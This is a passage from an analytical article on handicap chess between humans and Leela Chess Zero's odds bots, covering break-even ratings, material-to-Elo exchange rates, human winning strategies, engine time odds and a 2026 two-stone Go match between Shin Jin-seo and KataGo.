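The next challenge opened on 21 March 2026, again with a $300 prize, and Leela played without its two knights. This handicap is nominally equal to giving up a queen for a knight. Kaufman considers it slightly larger, but the bot that plays without its knights has its own network, and its results against humans had been almost as good. He also expected livelier games, because the bot takes more risks to win when it still has its queen.

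Drozdowski had already beaten the two-knights bot convincingly in test games at 3'+1", which he had not done at queen-for-knight odds. Kaufman therefore set the time limit at 3'+0" and stopped accepting 2'+1" as an alternative. He planned to allow 3'+1" only if several top blitz players failed first.

The winning condition also changed. The prize would go to the first player with at least ten wins and more wins than losses, over any number of games. The minimum presumably stops a player from claiming the money after one win and a string of draws. Leela Chess Zero's rules set no closing date. Kaufman expected that the winner would again have to be a grandmaster of Xiong's strength, or at least someone that strong in blitz.

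## How much skill is a missing piece worth?

The break-even rating, at which a human would score 50% against the bot, shows how much skill a handicap is worth. Kaufman has estimated it for most of the common handicaps. In March 2025, days after the bots began using search-contempt, his estimates for Lichess blitz at 5'+3" were 3200 with an extra knight, 3050 with an extra rook and 2550 with an extra queen. Only a few people were rated above 3000. Carlsen was at 3131, so on this estimate even he would have lost a match with an extra knight.

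People need much less skill when they have more time. After the Jerusalem event, the Leela Chess Zero project published Kaufman's estimates for classical games at 90'+30", this time as FIDE ratings: about 2600 at knight odds, about 2400 at rook odds and, more tentatively, about 2000 at two-knight odds. At knight and rook odds, he adds about 100 points for faster games at 45'+30". He also adds about 100 for Fischer Random chess, where the back-row pieces start in a random order, presumably because people can't use the openings they know.

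The table combines these estimates with performance ratings from blitz and a survey of queen-odds games that Kaufman cited in April 2025. Lichess and FIDE use different rating scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Handicap | Time control | Lichess blitz | FIDE | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 5'+3" | 3200 | – | estimate, March 2025 |
| Knight | 45'+30" | – | about 2700 | estimate, December 2025 |
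| Knight | 90'+30" | – | about 2600 | estimate, December 2025 |
| Rook | mostly 3'+2" | – | 2909 | performance, 59 games in 2025 |
| Rook | 5'+3" | 3050 | – | estimate, March 2025 |
| Rook and move | 5'+3" | 3000 | – | estimate, March 2025 |
| Rook | 45'+30" | – | about 2500 | estimate, December 2025 |
| Rook | 90'+30" | – | about 2400 | estimate, December 2025 |
| Two knights | 90'+30" | – | about 2000 | estimate, December 2025 |
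| Queen for knight | 3'+1" | 2860 | 2582 (blitz) | performance, March 2026 |
| Queen | 1'+1" | – | about 2550 | estimate, April 2025 |
| Queen | 3'+2" | 2767 | about 2350 | survey (Lichess) and estimate (FIDE), spring 2025 |
| Queen and move | 3'+2" | 2607 | – | survey, spring 2025 |
| Queen | 5'+3" | 2550 | – | estimate, March 2025 |
| Queen and move | 5'+3" | 2400 | – | estimate, March 2025 |

Some of these figures are probably out of date. In December 2025 the knight and rook bots still used the same network as a year earlier, so only their search had improved. The queen-odds bot has received two stronger networks since the spring of 2025, so its break-even rating is probably higher now than the table shows. The newest figure is for queen-for-knight odds. The Leela Chess Zero project suggests about 2800 as a fair Lichess blitz rating for that bot, because most people choose slightly slower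 games than the prize challenge's 3'+1" time control.

In July 2025, Kaufman gave an example of how quickly the estimates change. When the project first created the bot, it expected knight odds to produce an even contest with players rated about 2400 on Lichess. By then, the bot was beating such players overwhelmingly while giving odds of two knights.

### The exchange rate between material and Elo

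Dividing the difference between two break-even ratings by the difference in material gives an exchange rate. The usual 3-3-5-9 values are no use here because they describe endgames. For the starting position, Kaufman counts the f-pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3.5, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8. The March 2025 estimates then give:

knight to rook: (3200 − 3050) / (4 − 3) = 150 Elo per point

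rook to queen: (3050 − 2550) / (8 − 4) = 125 Elo per point

Over the whole range from knight to queen odds, one point of material offsets a skill difference of roughly 130 rating points. A player rated 130 points above an opponent should score about 68% against them in games without odds.

The classical estimates value each extra point of material at 200 Elo, whether the odds increase from a knight to a rook or from a knight to two knights. These estimates use FIDE's rating scale, so the difference from the blitz rate may only reflect the different scales.

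The close agreement between these rates is not independent evidence, because Kaufman derived his piece values from the results of odds games and would naturally have chosen values that fit them. He also rounded the ratings to the nearest 50 or 100. If the blitz estimates for the knight and the rook are each off by 25 points, the rate between them could be anything from 100 to 200.

In December 2024 Naphthalin published a much lower rate, about 70 Elo per point, for the bot that offers combinations of missing pieces. Part of the difference comes from the piece values used. Naphthalin counted a knight as 3, a rook as 4.6, a pair of bishops as 7 and a queen as 9. With these values, the knight and the queen are six points apart instead of five, which lowers the March 2025 rate from 130 to 108 Elo per point.

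The rest is harder to explain. Naphthalin's rule had to cover handicaps as large as a queen and two rooks, which only weak players need, and a piece is worth fewer Elo points among weak players. But Kaufman's experience of giving odds himself suggests that this isn't the whole reason. In a discussion that the forum user koedem (2019), in *Human odds games*, started, he listed the players who were an even match for him at about 10'+5":

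| Handicap Kaufman gave | Opponent's rating |
|---|---|
| Knight | 1800 |
| Rook | 1600 |
| Two knights, or queen for knight | 1400 |
| Rook and knight | 1200 |
| Queen | 1000 |

The difference between knight odds and queen odds is 800 Elo over five points of material, or 160 Elo per point, against opponents far weaker than most of Leela's.

Naphthalin's own figures don't fit a rate of 70 either. The same announcement put the gap between queen odds and queen for knight at more than 400 Elo. The two handicaps differ by one knight, worth three points, so the rate would be at least 133 Elo per point. But each of those two handicaps had its own bot and settings, while the 70-Elo rule was meant for one bot playing many handicaps. The rule is probably best used as a rough ranking of that bot's handicaps. For a single piece against master-level players, 130 is the better figure.

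Neither rate holds for every combination. Two rooks equal a queen by Kaufman's values, but the Leela Chess Zero project reports that its engine plays much better without its queen than without both rooks. Kaufman thinks that might change with a network trained for two-rook odds. The measured value of a piece therefore depends partly on how well the engine has learned to play without it.

Kaufman's *Some handicap results and conclusions* puts Komodo's rating in even games at about 3400 and its performance at knight odds in the lower 1900s on FIDE's scale, a drop of nearly 1,500 points. Leela now breaks even at knight odds against opponents rated about 2700 in games of similar length. If its rating in even games is between 3400 and 3600, its drop is only 700 to 900 points. Comparisons between engine ratings and FIDE ratings are rough, but this one suggests that much of Komodo's drop came from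 playing badly when a knight down.

### Why a rook is worth less than five points at the start

An extra rook takes a long time to come into play, as titotal found against Stockfish, while a knight can move at once. koedem had the same trouble in rook-odds games against Komodo and usually got outplayed. koedem eventually solved this by giving up the rook for a knight or bishop, which lost about two points of material but left an extra piece that could be used immediately.

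Kaufman replied that a rook is still the larger handicap at every level, because most games open up and a rook is much stronger than a knight in the endgame. In 2019 he put the rook-to-knight ratio at 7 to 5, close to the 4 to 3 in his later values and well below the nominal 5 to 3. In Jerusalem he concluded that rook odds are closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds.

All these numbers depend on which pawn is chosen, because the f-pawn is worth more than most others. Kaufman counted a knight as four pawns in his posts about Komodo, but as three f-pawns in his later scale.

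### Why a piece is worth more between strong players

*Elo Win Probability Calculator*, a web page about ratings, defines a player as "one pawn stronger" than an opponent if he can give up a pawn and still expect to score 50%. This scale has no fixed conversion into Elo, because the same piece is worth more rating points as the players get stronger.

titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates for a knight. It is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is an International Master, about 600 when he is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds. In 2019 Kaufman also offered a formula for games at 15'+10":

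fair rating gap = value of the handicap × (average rating of the two players / 2000)²

The value is 100 for the f-pawn, 500 for a knight and 700 for a rook, plus 100 if the stronger side plays Black. Readers can check the formula against the pairs of players in the passage titotal quotes. In the top row, the stronger player's rating of 3400 is a typical International Master's 2400 plus 1,000 points.

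| Stronger and weaker player | Average | Kaufman's estimate for a knight | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3400 and 2400 | 2900 | about 1000 | 1051 |
| 2400 and 1800 | 2100 | 600 | 551 |
| 1800 and 1400 | 1600 | 400 | 320 |
| 1400 and 1100 | 1250 | 300 | 195 |
| 1100 and 900 | 1000 | 200 | 125 |

The formula works well for strong players, but its values are too low for weak ones. It also roughly fits games between engines. When Komodo played about 400 games against itself without White's f-pawn, the missing pawn was worth 390 Elo, and the formula gives 289. Pawn and move was worth 668, and the formula gives 578. For a knight, Kaufman converted Komodo's evaluation of the starting position into 1,461 Elo, and the formula gives 1,445. He knew the engine results when he proposed the formula, so they aren't an independent test. Kai Laskos, another forum member, also warned that 400 games are too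 few at the larger handicaps, where a handful of draws and losses can change the result considerably.

Kaufman's explanation is that weaker players are more likely to lose a piece or more by accident, so an extra knight at the start decides fewer games. In a simple model, two equal players make errors that shift the material balance by a random amount over the game, and whoever is ahead at the end wins. One player starts three points ahead. If the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 15 points, as it might be for children, that player wins 58% of the time, so the head start is worth about 55 Elo. If the typical shift is 1.5 points, the player wins 98% of the time, and the head start is worth about 650 Elo.

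The same should be true when one person plays at different speeds. With more time to think, the player blunders less, so the extra piece should count for more.

### The clock and the first move

Leela Chess Zero's report estimates the effect of the clock at rook odds at 600 Elo, based on the difference between the bot's performance ratings of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem. The usual estimate for the same change in time control in even games is about 500 Elo, so the report concludes that the clock matters more in odds games.

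That conclusion is uncertain. Leela's performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417, which reduces the difference to 492 and removes the extra effect. The opponents' average ratings in the two sets of games also differed by more than 500 points.

Kaufman's estimate for Nakamura, that three times as much thinking time is worth about 200 Elo, gives another way to calculate the effect:

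gain from extra time = 200 × log(T₂ / T₁) / log 3

T₁ and T₂ are the estimated lengths of the two games. By Lichess's method, 3'+2" comes to 4.3 minutes and 90'+30" to 110, so the formula gives 589 points. For the change from 45'+30" to 90'+30", it gives 96 points, and Kaufman estimates 100. For knights and rooks, the 200-point rule agrees well with his other figures.

At queen odds the clock had a much larger effect. Leela's rating on the queen-odds leaderboard in late 2024 fell by nearly 370 points when the human's time roughly tripled. In the spring of 2025 the survey's break-even rating at 3'+2" was 217 points above Kaufman's estimate at 5'+3", though the longer game gives the human only about 1.6 times as much time. The leaderboard's rate would predict a difference of only about 160 points, so the two estimates probably disagree somewhat. Time probably matters more at queen odds because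 a player with an extra queen rarely needs brilliant moves and mainly has to check each move for blunders, which is much easier with extra time.

The increment also matters more than the formula predicts. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the Leela Chess Zero project found that the bot performed more than 100 points better at the faster limits than at 3'+1". The formula gives about 37 points for one extra second a move, or about 60 if games last 70 moves. But most people played the slower games after practising at the faster ones, so some of the difference came from experience.

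At queen-for-knight odds and a 90'+30" time control, the 200-point rule would lower the bot's performance on FIDE's classical scale from 2614 to about 2000, the same as the estimate for two-knight odds. If the time control matters as much as it does at full queen odds, the figure would be nearer 1500.

Estimates of the cost of playing Black are mostly between 100 and 160 Elo:

- Naphthalin puts it at about 100, which is more than in ordinary chess.
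- The survey of queen-odds games gives 160, and Kaufman's March 2025 estimates give 150 for the same handicap.
- At rook odds Leela Chess Zero expected a difference of 150 in early 2024, when the bot was new, but Kaufman's March 2025 estimates give only 50.

Moving second is about as large a handicap for Leela as giving up one more point of material. The handicap is larger between equal engines. Without the f-pawn, Komodo lost 390 Elo as White and 668 as Black, a difference of 278.

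### How reliable are the online games?

More than a million games are not enough to settle these numbers, because the games are unrated, people choose when to start and stop, and a few regulars play thousands each. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong, shows how much this matters. The analyst took games from the bot that offers several missing pieces, sorted them by handicap and time control, and grouped them by the human's Lichess rating. Many groups contained very few games, and the graphs mixed games with Leela as White and as Black. Among players rated 1400 to 1499 with an extra queen and two rooks, one person who had played more than a thousand games caused a spike in the results.

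The analyst won slightly more often than the data predicted and suspected that the data favoured Leela. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing often want another try. Suppose two players are both rated 2000. One scores 60% and stops after 10 games, and the other scores 10% over 90 games. Together they score 15% across the 100 games, although their individual scores average 35%.

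Leela's speed may also distort the results, because people tend to match it and play faster than they would against a human. A commenter said he also resigned earlier than usual, since the games were unrated and the bot would always accept a rematch.

Another reader asked for a graph of handicap against rating, so the analyst fitted a curve to the results at each handicap and plotted the rating at which it crossed 50%. The analyst asked people not to share the graph without its caveats. Few strong players had played at the smallest handicaps, so the curve extended beyond the data there. The analyst also guessed that all the ratings were too high by a couple of hundred points. If Kaufman's blitz estimates have the same bias, the true figure for the queen at 5'+3" would be nearer 2350 than 2550 on Lichess's scale.

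Practice has the opposite effect. One commenter, rated about 2470 in blitz, lost his first games at queen odds, gradually worked out how to play, and stopped after about 70 games, once his score had passed 50%. Stopping then inflated his result, but he had clearly improved.

The queen-odds leaderboard, which Restrepo copied into Kaufman's discussion of the Nakamura match on 20 May 2025, shows how much specialised practice can help. Benjamin was second with 2949. Restrepo was eighteenth with 2637 after 4,901 games, about 600 points above his Lichess rating at the time. The leaderboard uses its own scale, which may account for some of that gap. But Restrepo has also spent thousands of games learning to lock the position and hold a draw, a skill that an ordinary rating doesn't measure.

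Players' impressions are less reliable than records. One regular wrote in Kaufman's queen-odds thread that the bot was "quite easy to beat" with three to ten minutes on the clock. In December he looked up his results and found he had won about 20% of some 1,400 games, though he said many were at faster time limits.

Nearly all the break-even estimates come from the people who build and run the bots, especially Kaufman. He says the prize challenges are meant to increase interest in the bots as well as to measure them. However, he has both underestimated and overestimated the bots. In May 2025 he expected a blitz match between Nakamura and Leela's rook-odds bot to be a toss-up, but the bot won by five points. At two-knight odds in Jerusalem, the bot did much worse than he expected.

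The differences between the handicaps' break-even ratings are probably more reliable than the ratings themselves. If early resignations and hurried play inflate every bot's results by about 200 Elo, every blitz estimate in the table is too high by that amount, but the error cancels when one rating is subtracted from another. The exchange rate of about 130 Elo per point of material would therefore not change.

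## How is an extra piece lost again, and how is it turned into a win?

Strong players who lose with an extra piece rarely give it straight back. The 18 rook-odds games that Leela won in Jerusalem contained few obvious blunders, according to Leela Chess Zero. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by the human made the game close, and further small errors usually decided it. The mistakes were mostly missed tactics that a master can see with enough time, but there were so many tactics to watch for that the humans eventually missed one or ran short of time.

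### How Leela recovers the material

The side with more material wants to trade pieces, so Leela often avoids trades, even when this weakens its position. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating when its opponent offers to trade knights. An opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish the retreat, but humans often don't. ArnieChipmunk, the Candidate Master who needed almost 100 attempts to win at rook odds, gives an extreme example in *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*. In one queen-odds opening, Leela brought a knight out on its first move and had returned it to the back row by its third.

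Sadler notes that Leela often gives up a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece to create winning chances. ArnieChipmunk found that Leela's pieces always seemed better placed than his own. His extra rook usually did nothing, while Leela's only rook supported the attack.

A row of advanced pawns can shut in pieces worth far more than the pawns themselves, because a piece can't safely stop on a square that an enemy pawn attacks. In one 2024 game, an advanced pawn confined Navara's king to the back row while a knight on the far side of the board stood undefended. Navara was two pawns ahead after the tactics but still lost.

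At the larger handicaps, Leela also chooses unusual pawn structures, where its opponents lack the experience they rely on in familiar ones. At knight odds it mostly plays standard openings.

When every move loses, Leela picks the one that is hardest to punish. Uri Blass illustrated how this differs from other engines with a position that the Soviet program Kaissa reached in the 1970s. Kaissa was in check and gave up a rook for nothing rather than move its king, which would have allowed a forced checkmate beginning with a queen sacrifice. Blass reported in a discussion with Kaufman that Komodo Dragon also gave up the rook, and he believed that Leela's knight-odds version would move the king.

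Alex Brunetti, another forum member, objected that Black would still be losing even if White missed the checkmate. Kaufman replied that giving up the rook was practically the same as resigning, while even a grandmaster might overlook the sacrifice and would then have to find other good moves.

Sometimes the material comes back all at once. In January 2025 Leela played a one-minute game without its queen against a FIDE Master whose Lichess bullet rating was 3001. The moves appear in a discussion with Blass. After 22 moves Leela was ten points behind by the standard count, one more than at the start. Seven moves later it was one point behind:

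- Its opponent left a knight undefended while lining up his rooks against Leela's king.
- A Leela knight then attacked his queen and a rook at the same time and won the rook.
- Leela's rooks captured two bishops. Pawns protected both bishops but couldn't recapture, because moving either pawn would have exposed the king to attack.

He resigned on move 32, still a point ahead.

### A game that Leela won

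Sadler gives the moves of a slower recovery, a blitz game from 29 March 2024. Leela played White without its queenside knight against Batancr, rated 2354. This early version of the bot used an ordinary network with contempt.

On move 5 Leela left a pawn undefended where Batancr's queen could take it. He declined, and two moves later Leela returned a bishop to its starting square to protect the pawn. On move 12 Leela offered to trade that bishop for the one guarding Batancr's king. Batancr didn't accept, so Leela made the trade itself on move 14. Sadler explains that Leela often makes such trades despite having less material, because removing an active enemy piece makes the remaining ones easier to hem in.

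Leela next advanced its kingside pawns. One drove a knight back to its starting square and another attacked the second knight. Batancr was a knight ahead, so he left the second knight where it was, willing to give it up for a pawn to break up Leela's advance. Leela castled instead of taking it, and Batancr moved it away. The material count hadn't changed, but Leela's pawns now controlled much more of the board.

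On move 23 Batancr sent a rook deep into Leela's half. Leela's pawns and pieces covered its way back, though it looked active there. His other rook had to defend a pawn and was blocked by one of his own knights. On move 28 Leela moved its king next to the advanced rook, which could not escape. Batancr gave it up for a knight. After another trade, Leela was only one point behind in material.

Leela now had a queen and two rooks against a queen, rook, bishop and knight. The bishop and knight could do very little behind Leela's chain of pawns. Leela then attacked a weak pawn on the other side of the board. Batancr moved his queen to protect it, which left a square on his back row unguarded, and Leela gave check there with a rook. Leela captured his last rook on move 37, and he resigned.

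The rook's advance seems to have been the serious mistake, but it was dangerous only because earlier moves had let Leela's pawns get so far forward.

### What 97% accuracy means

The Leela Chess Zero project also checked the Lichess accuracy scores for the Jerusalem games. No human won a rook-odds game with a score below 97%. Some players lost with scores of 90–92%, and some drew with scores of up to 94%.

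On Lichess, accuracy measures how much a player's moves reduced the chance of winning, according to Stockfish. The site first converts Stockfish's evaluation into a percentage:

winning chance = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c))

Here c is the evaluation in centipawns. Each move then gets a score based on d, the number of percentage points by which it lowered the winning chance:

move accuracy = 103.17 × e^(−0.0435 × d) − 3.17

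A move that loses nothing scores 100%. Mistakes that lose the same amount of material score differently depending on the position. The table shows three moves that each lose two pawns' worth of advantage.

| Evaluation before and after | Winning chance | Move accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| level, then 2 pawns behind | 50% to 32% | 45% |
| 5 pawns ahead, then 3 | 86% to 75% | 60% |
| 10 pawns ahead, then 8 | 98% to 95% | 89% |

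The score for a whole game combines two averages. One gives more weight to moves in stretches where the evaluation swings, and the other is a harmonic mean, which a single bad move lowers sharply.

If every move were equally accurate, an accuracy score of 97% would mean losing about 0.7 percentage points of winning chance per move, or 27 points over 40 moves, while a score of 91% would mean losing about 2.1 points per move, or 84 over 40 moves. A player who starts five pawns ahead has an 86% winning chance on this scale, so a player scoring 91% would lose almost all of that chance unless the opponent also made mistakes. The scale comes from games between players rated about 2300, and the real winning chance against Leela is lower.

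Leela Chess Zero concludes that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. That is probably too strong, because there were only five human wins and high accuracy is partly a result of winning. A player who is winning easily spends much of the game in positions where most sensible moves score well, and Lichess gives the same warning about lopsided positions. Still, the accuracy scores in the lost games show how little a player can give away and still win.

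At queen odds the figure is almost useless. M Ansari, a regular on Kaufman's forum, often found that both he and the bot had scored 99% in games he won, although he had deliberately played weak moves to force trades. Kaufman replied that he thought Lichess ignores positions where one side is more than ten pawns ahead. Even if it doesn't, the table shows that mistakes have little effect when the advantage is that large.

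### How humans keep the advantage

In Jerusalem, all five humans who won at rook odds simplified into winning endgames. One of them had a queen against a rook and won only after a long struggle. Simplifying had also worked for Neuman and Smerdon against Komodo, but Leela avoids many of the trades that Komodo accepted.

Humans therefore often have to give something up to get a trade. Ansari recommends trading a bishop for a knight in the opening even if it leaves a slightly worse position, and offering a rook for a bishop, which the bot usually declines. If Leela threatens to trap the queen, he would give it up for less than its full value, as long as the remaining position is simple and winning. He would also rather play a weak move that stops all counterplay than look for the strongest one.

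Early development also matters, because an extra piece usually does little from its starting square, as titotal found with his rook. King safety matters because checkmate ends the game regardless of material. ArnieChipmunk and his clubmates, most of them rated 2200 or higher by FIDE, lost their first three games at queen odds. They began to win some games with three minutes plus two seconds per move once they focused on staying calm, keeping the position open and simple, protecting the king and trading pieces.

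Navara followed much the same rules, and his fifth game shows how patient the method can be. With very little time on his clock, he traded pieces one after another and stopped every attempt at counterplay. Then he brought a knight around by a long route and forced one of Leela's pawns onto a square where he could win it.

Benjamin's two wins in 2025 both came from closed positions, which seems to conflict with the advice to keep the position open. The pawns in those games were symmetrical, and according to VnExpress such structures have long been a weakness of chess computers. But Leela Chess Zero reports that in the queen-for-knight games Leela often aimed for closed positions, where the human could hardly make progress without giving material back. Nakamura wanted to avoid closed positions in his knight-odds match but couldn't.

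The time control and the pawn structure probably explain much of the difference, though two wins are too few to test this. In a closed position with symmetrical pawns, neither side has many targets, so a player with an hour can slowly prepare to use an extra piece, which a blitz player doesn't have time to do. Many of the structures Leela chooses are also asymmetrical and unfamiliar, which gives the side with fewer pieces something to attack.

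A completely blocked position is useful mainly for drawing, as in Restrepo's games at rook odds. One of his draws, in April 2025, lasted 86 moves without a capture. In an earlier series of ten games against the queen-for-knight bot at 3'+2", he drew nine and lost one.

### A win against the knight-odds bot

ArnieChipmunk's win with Black shows how returning material can help. Leela was playing without its kingside knight. He had noticed that Leela often played the Center Game, an opening in which White brings the queen out on move 3. He had written a book on this opening and found a line in which Leela made some odd moves and got a bad position.

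He kept failing to win from there. Eventually he settled on a variation in which he gave back his extra piece for a pawn. This cut his lead from three points to one by the standard count, but it gave him a simple endgame that he was sure was winning, with a rook, a bishop and little for Leela to attack.

He lost his first few games from this endgame. He learned to bring his rook far up the board, where it could force a trade or attack a pawn, to put his queenside pawns on dark squares, and to choose his king's route according to where Leela placed its pieces. Leela kept following the same plan, so he could correct one mistake at a time. Stockfish didn't consider that plan the best defence, and he compares it with the bot's odd openings because in both cases the bot plays as if its opponent will go wrong.

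At about three in the morning he finally got the endgame again. He advanced his king, gave up his bishop so that a pawn could reach the last row and become a queen, and checkmated. The win had taken almost a thousand games, in which he scored barely 1%.

He had won with White in a similar way after about 150 attempts. In some openings, Leela castled kingside early and let him attack by advancing the pawn in front of his rook. He resigned other games as early as the second or third move to get this set-up more often.

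Later he beat the version without a queenside knight. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, he explains that closed openings suit Leela, while sharp, open ones let a patient opponent find a decisive advantage by trial and error. He chose the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century opening with a terrible reputation, together with a rook sacrifice that Morphy had devised. Leela played into this line, and he won after several failed attempts. He needed dozens of moves to win the final endgame, even though he had three extra passed pawns, which no enemy pawn could stop.

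These wins depend on unlimited rematches against an opponent that doesn't learn from a loss by itself. A grandmaster in an eight-game match can't give up hundreds of games while waiting for a favourite opening. The method also stops working if Kaufman removes the losing line from the bot's opening book.

### When few pieces are left

Most tactics need several pieces working together, so each trade leaves Leela with fewer ways to set problems. For example, a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, had lost several times at queen odds. The commenter then tried a larger handicap, with Leela starting without its knights and bishops. In nine games over about 40 minutes, the commenter drew once by stalemate and won once.

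The commenter gave back some material to force a trade and was still seven points ahead. Once Leela was down to a king and a rook, it had at most 22 possible moves, so the commenter could check before each turn that none of them did any damage.

Two knights and two bishops are worth 12 points by the standard count, and so are a queen and a knight. But removing the queen and knight leaves Leela with five pieces instead of three. The commenter expected to lose at queen-and-knight odds, because each extra piece would mean more trades to complete before the next blunder. That is only a guess, but if it is right, the number of pieces Leela has left matters as well as their value.

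One of the last ways for the losing side to save a game is stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. Leela saved its endgame against Navara this way. It gave away the last pawns it could still move, and when he captured the final one, it had no legal move. The analyst who compiled the LeelaPieceOdds data also learned to be careful at this stage, after the bot forced a stalemate a couple of times.

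Leela has weaknesses in good positions too. The early bots limited their search because searching longer made them abandon their traps, but the same limit could make them miss a win once the game was level or better. In January 2025 Blass suggested a longer search in winning positions. Kaufman agreed and said the programmers had similar ideas but hadn't had time to implement them. By December, the team had made the rook-odds bot search more nodes whenever its position was no longer objectively lost, so a human who lets the game become level now faces a stronger opponent.

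## Do handicaps in computing time and in Go show the same pattern?

An engine can give odds in thinking time instead of pieces. It starts with a full set but examines far fewer positions than its opponent, so the result shows how far good judgement can make up for less calculation. In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones. A stronger player can overcome a large handicap in both cases. But Go programs stronger than any human have also lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

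### A hundredth of the time

Hobbyists ran the tests at the largest time odds. Agron Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* reports a 100-game match from spring 2026 between Stockfish 18 and Houdini 6.03, a leading engine from the years before Stockfish used a neural network. Houdini had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. Stockfish had one per cent of that, nine seconds plus a tenth of a second a move, and less memory. Both ran on the same desktop processor. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 49 and lost 10. By the Elo formula, that result put it about 110 points ahead, with a range of 65 to 160 after allowing for sampling error.

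Kovaci then gave Houdini the same hundredfold time advantage against 20 modern engines. Houdini scored 299½ points in 600 games, so this was almost exactly the break-even handicap against the group as a whole. Kovaci reports that Stockfish 17 scored 20 out of 30 against Houdini, while an engine called Berserk scored only 12. Some of the tables label the modern engines "5Pct", which might mean that they had a twentieth of Houdini's time. But in the published games they used less than a second for nearly every move, which fits a hundredth better.

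Kovaci credits the neural networks, which judge positions better than Houdini's hand-written rules. Stockfish's search has also improved, and the match result doesn't show how much each change contributed. A commenter objected that Houdini 6 was an illegal copy of older Stockfish code. If so, the match mostly compared an old Stockfish with a new one, which hardly weakens it as a measure of progress. Moving so fast still hurt Stockfish 17 in one game. Its evaluation put it 2½ pawns ahead on move 33, but it lost because Houdini calculated the tactics further.

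By Kaufman's rule that tripling the thinking time adds 200 Elo, a hundredfold increase would raise a human's rating by about 840 points. Engines seem to gain much less. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1* (2025), a post on Chess.com, gives ratings of 3148 for Stockfish 1.9.1 and 3644 for Stockfish 17.1 on CCRL, a rating list for engines. Houdini 6 is stronger than Stockfish 1.9.1, so with equal time it should trail the newest Stockfish by no more than about 500 points. With a hundred times as much time it still trailed by 110, so the extra time probably added less than 400. The post also describes a game in which Stockfish 17.1, with one minute, beat Stockfish 1.9.1, with two hours, but one game is very little evidence.

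A neural engine can also play without searching, by choosing the move its network rates highest. The clearest figures are for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo's network without search as competitive with top professionals in one place and comparable to a top-100 European player in another. These levels are very different, but both are far above an ordinary club player's.

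KataGo needs only 64 visits a move to pass the best humans, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). A visit is roughly what chess programmers call a node. The team also trained a Go program with a different kind of network, using far less computing than KataGo's training took. That program needed 32,768 visits a move to reach the level of top humans. A weaker network can therefore reach a similar level, but with 512 times as many visits in this case.

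### Professionals with two extra stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, with Black moving first. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In a handicap game, Black starts with two or more stones already on the board, and White moves first.

Go programs used to need extra stones against professionals. In 2013, Crazy Stone received four when it beat the Japanese professional Yoshio Ishida. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 on even terms. By December 2019, Lee was receiving stones against the Korean program HanDol. According to The Korea Times (2021), he won the first game with two stones, lost the second on even terms, and lost the third with two stones again.

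The latest evidence is a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won 2–1. The handicap gave him an estimated lead of 18.5 points and, by the computer's evaluation, a 99% chance of winning. That percentage overstates a human's chances, because a human is much more likely than KataGo to lose such a lead.

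Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that the organisers stopped it from calculating during Shin's turns. Even so, the 20-second limit probably made little difference. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could examine 26,000 variations in that time. If each variation was one visit, that is about 400 times as many visits as it needs to surpass humans.

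Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead, but he hadn't prepared for KataGo's second move in the first game. Son quotes Shin's estimate in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the move lost KataGo about a point. It also made a month of preparation useless. On move 103 Shin tried to split White's stones and lost the lead, and he resigned after 245 moves with almost two hours left on his clock.

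In the second game Shin chose a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to complicate the game. He did start one large fight in the centre, after checking that he had enough time to calculate it. He won that game by 4½ points and the third by 11½. Segye Ilbo quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang, who was impressed that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in one corner to keep the position simple.

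Smerdon, with an extra knight, beat Komodo in much the same way. Shin also noticed that KataGo took no desperate risks when behind. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, he says defending a lead would hardly work in an even game, where he would have to return to his usual fighting style.

KataGo learned by playing itself, so its training did little to favor moves that a human would answer badly. A Go program trained against programs that imitate humans, as Leela was, might give Shin two stones and win, but no such program played in the match.

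Estimates of how many stones the best humans need vary widely. Before Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo, some analysts suggested six. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones and often won at three or four. Shin thought three stones would make him the favourite, but International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice with two.

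Three games are too few to settle the question. If KataGo had an 80% chance of winning each game, Shin would still win at least two of the three about one time in ten. He said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently. With five hours to think, the best human probably needs two or three stones, and six stones now looks like too many for a player of Shin's strength.

### How Go programs lose to a weak opponent

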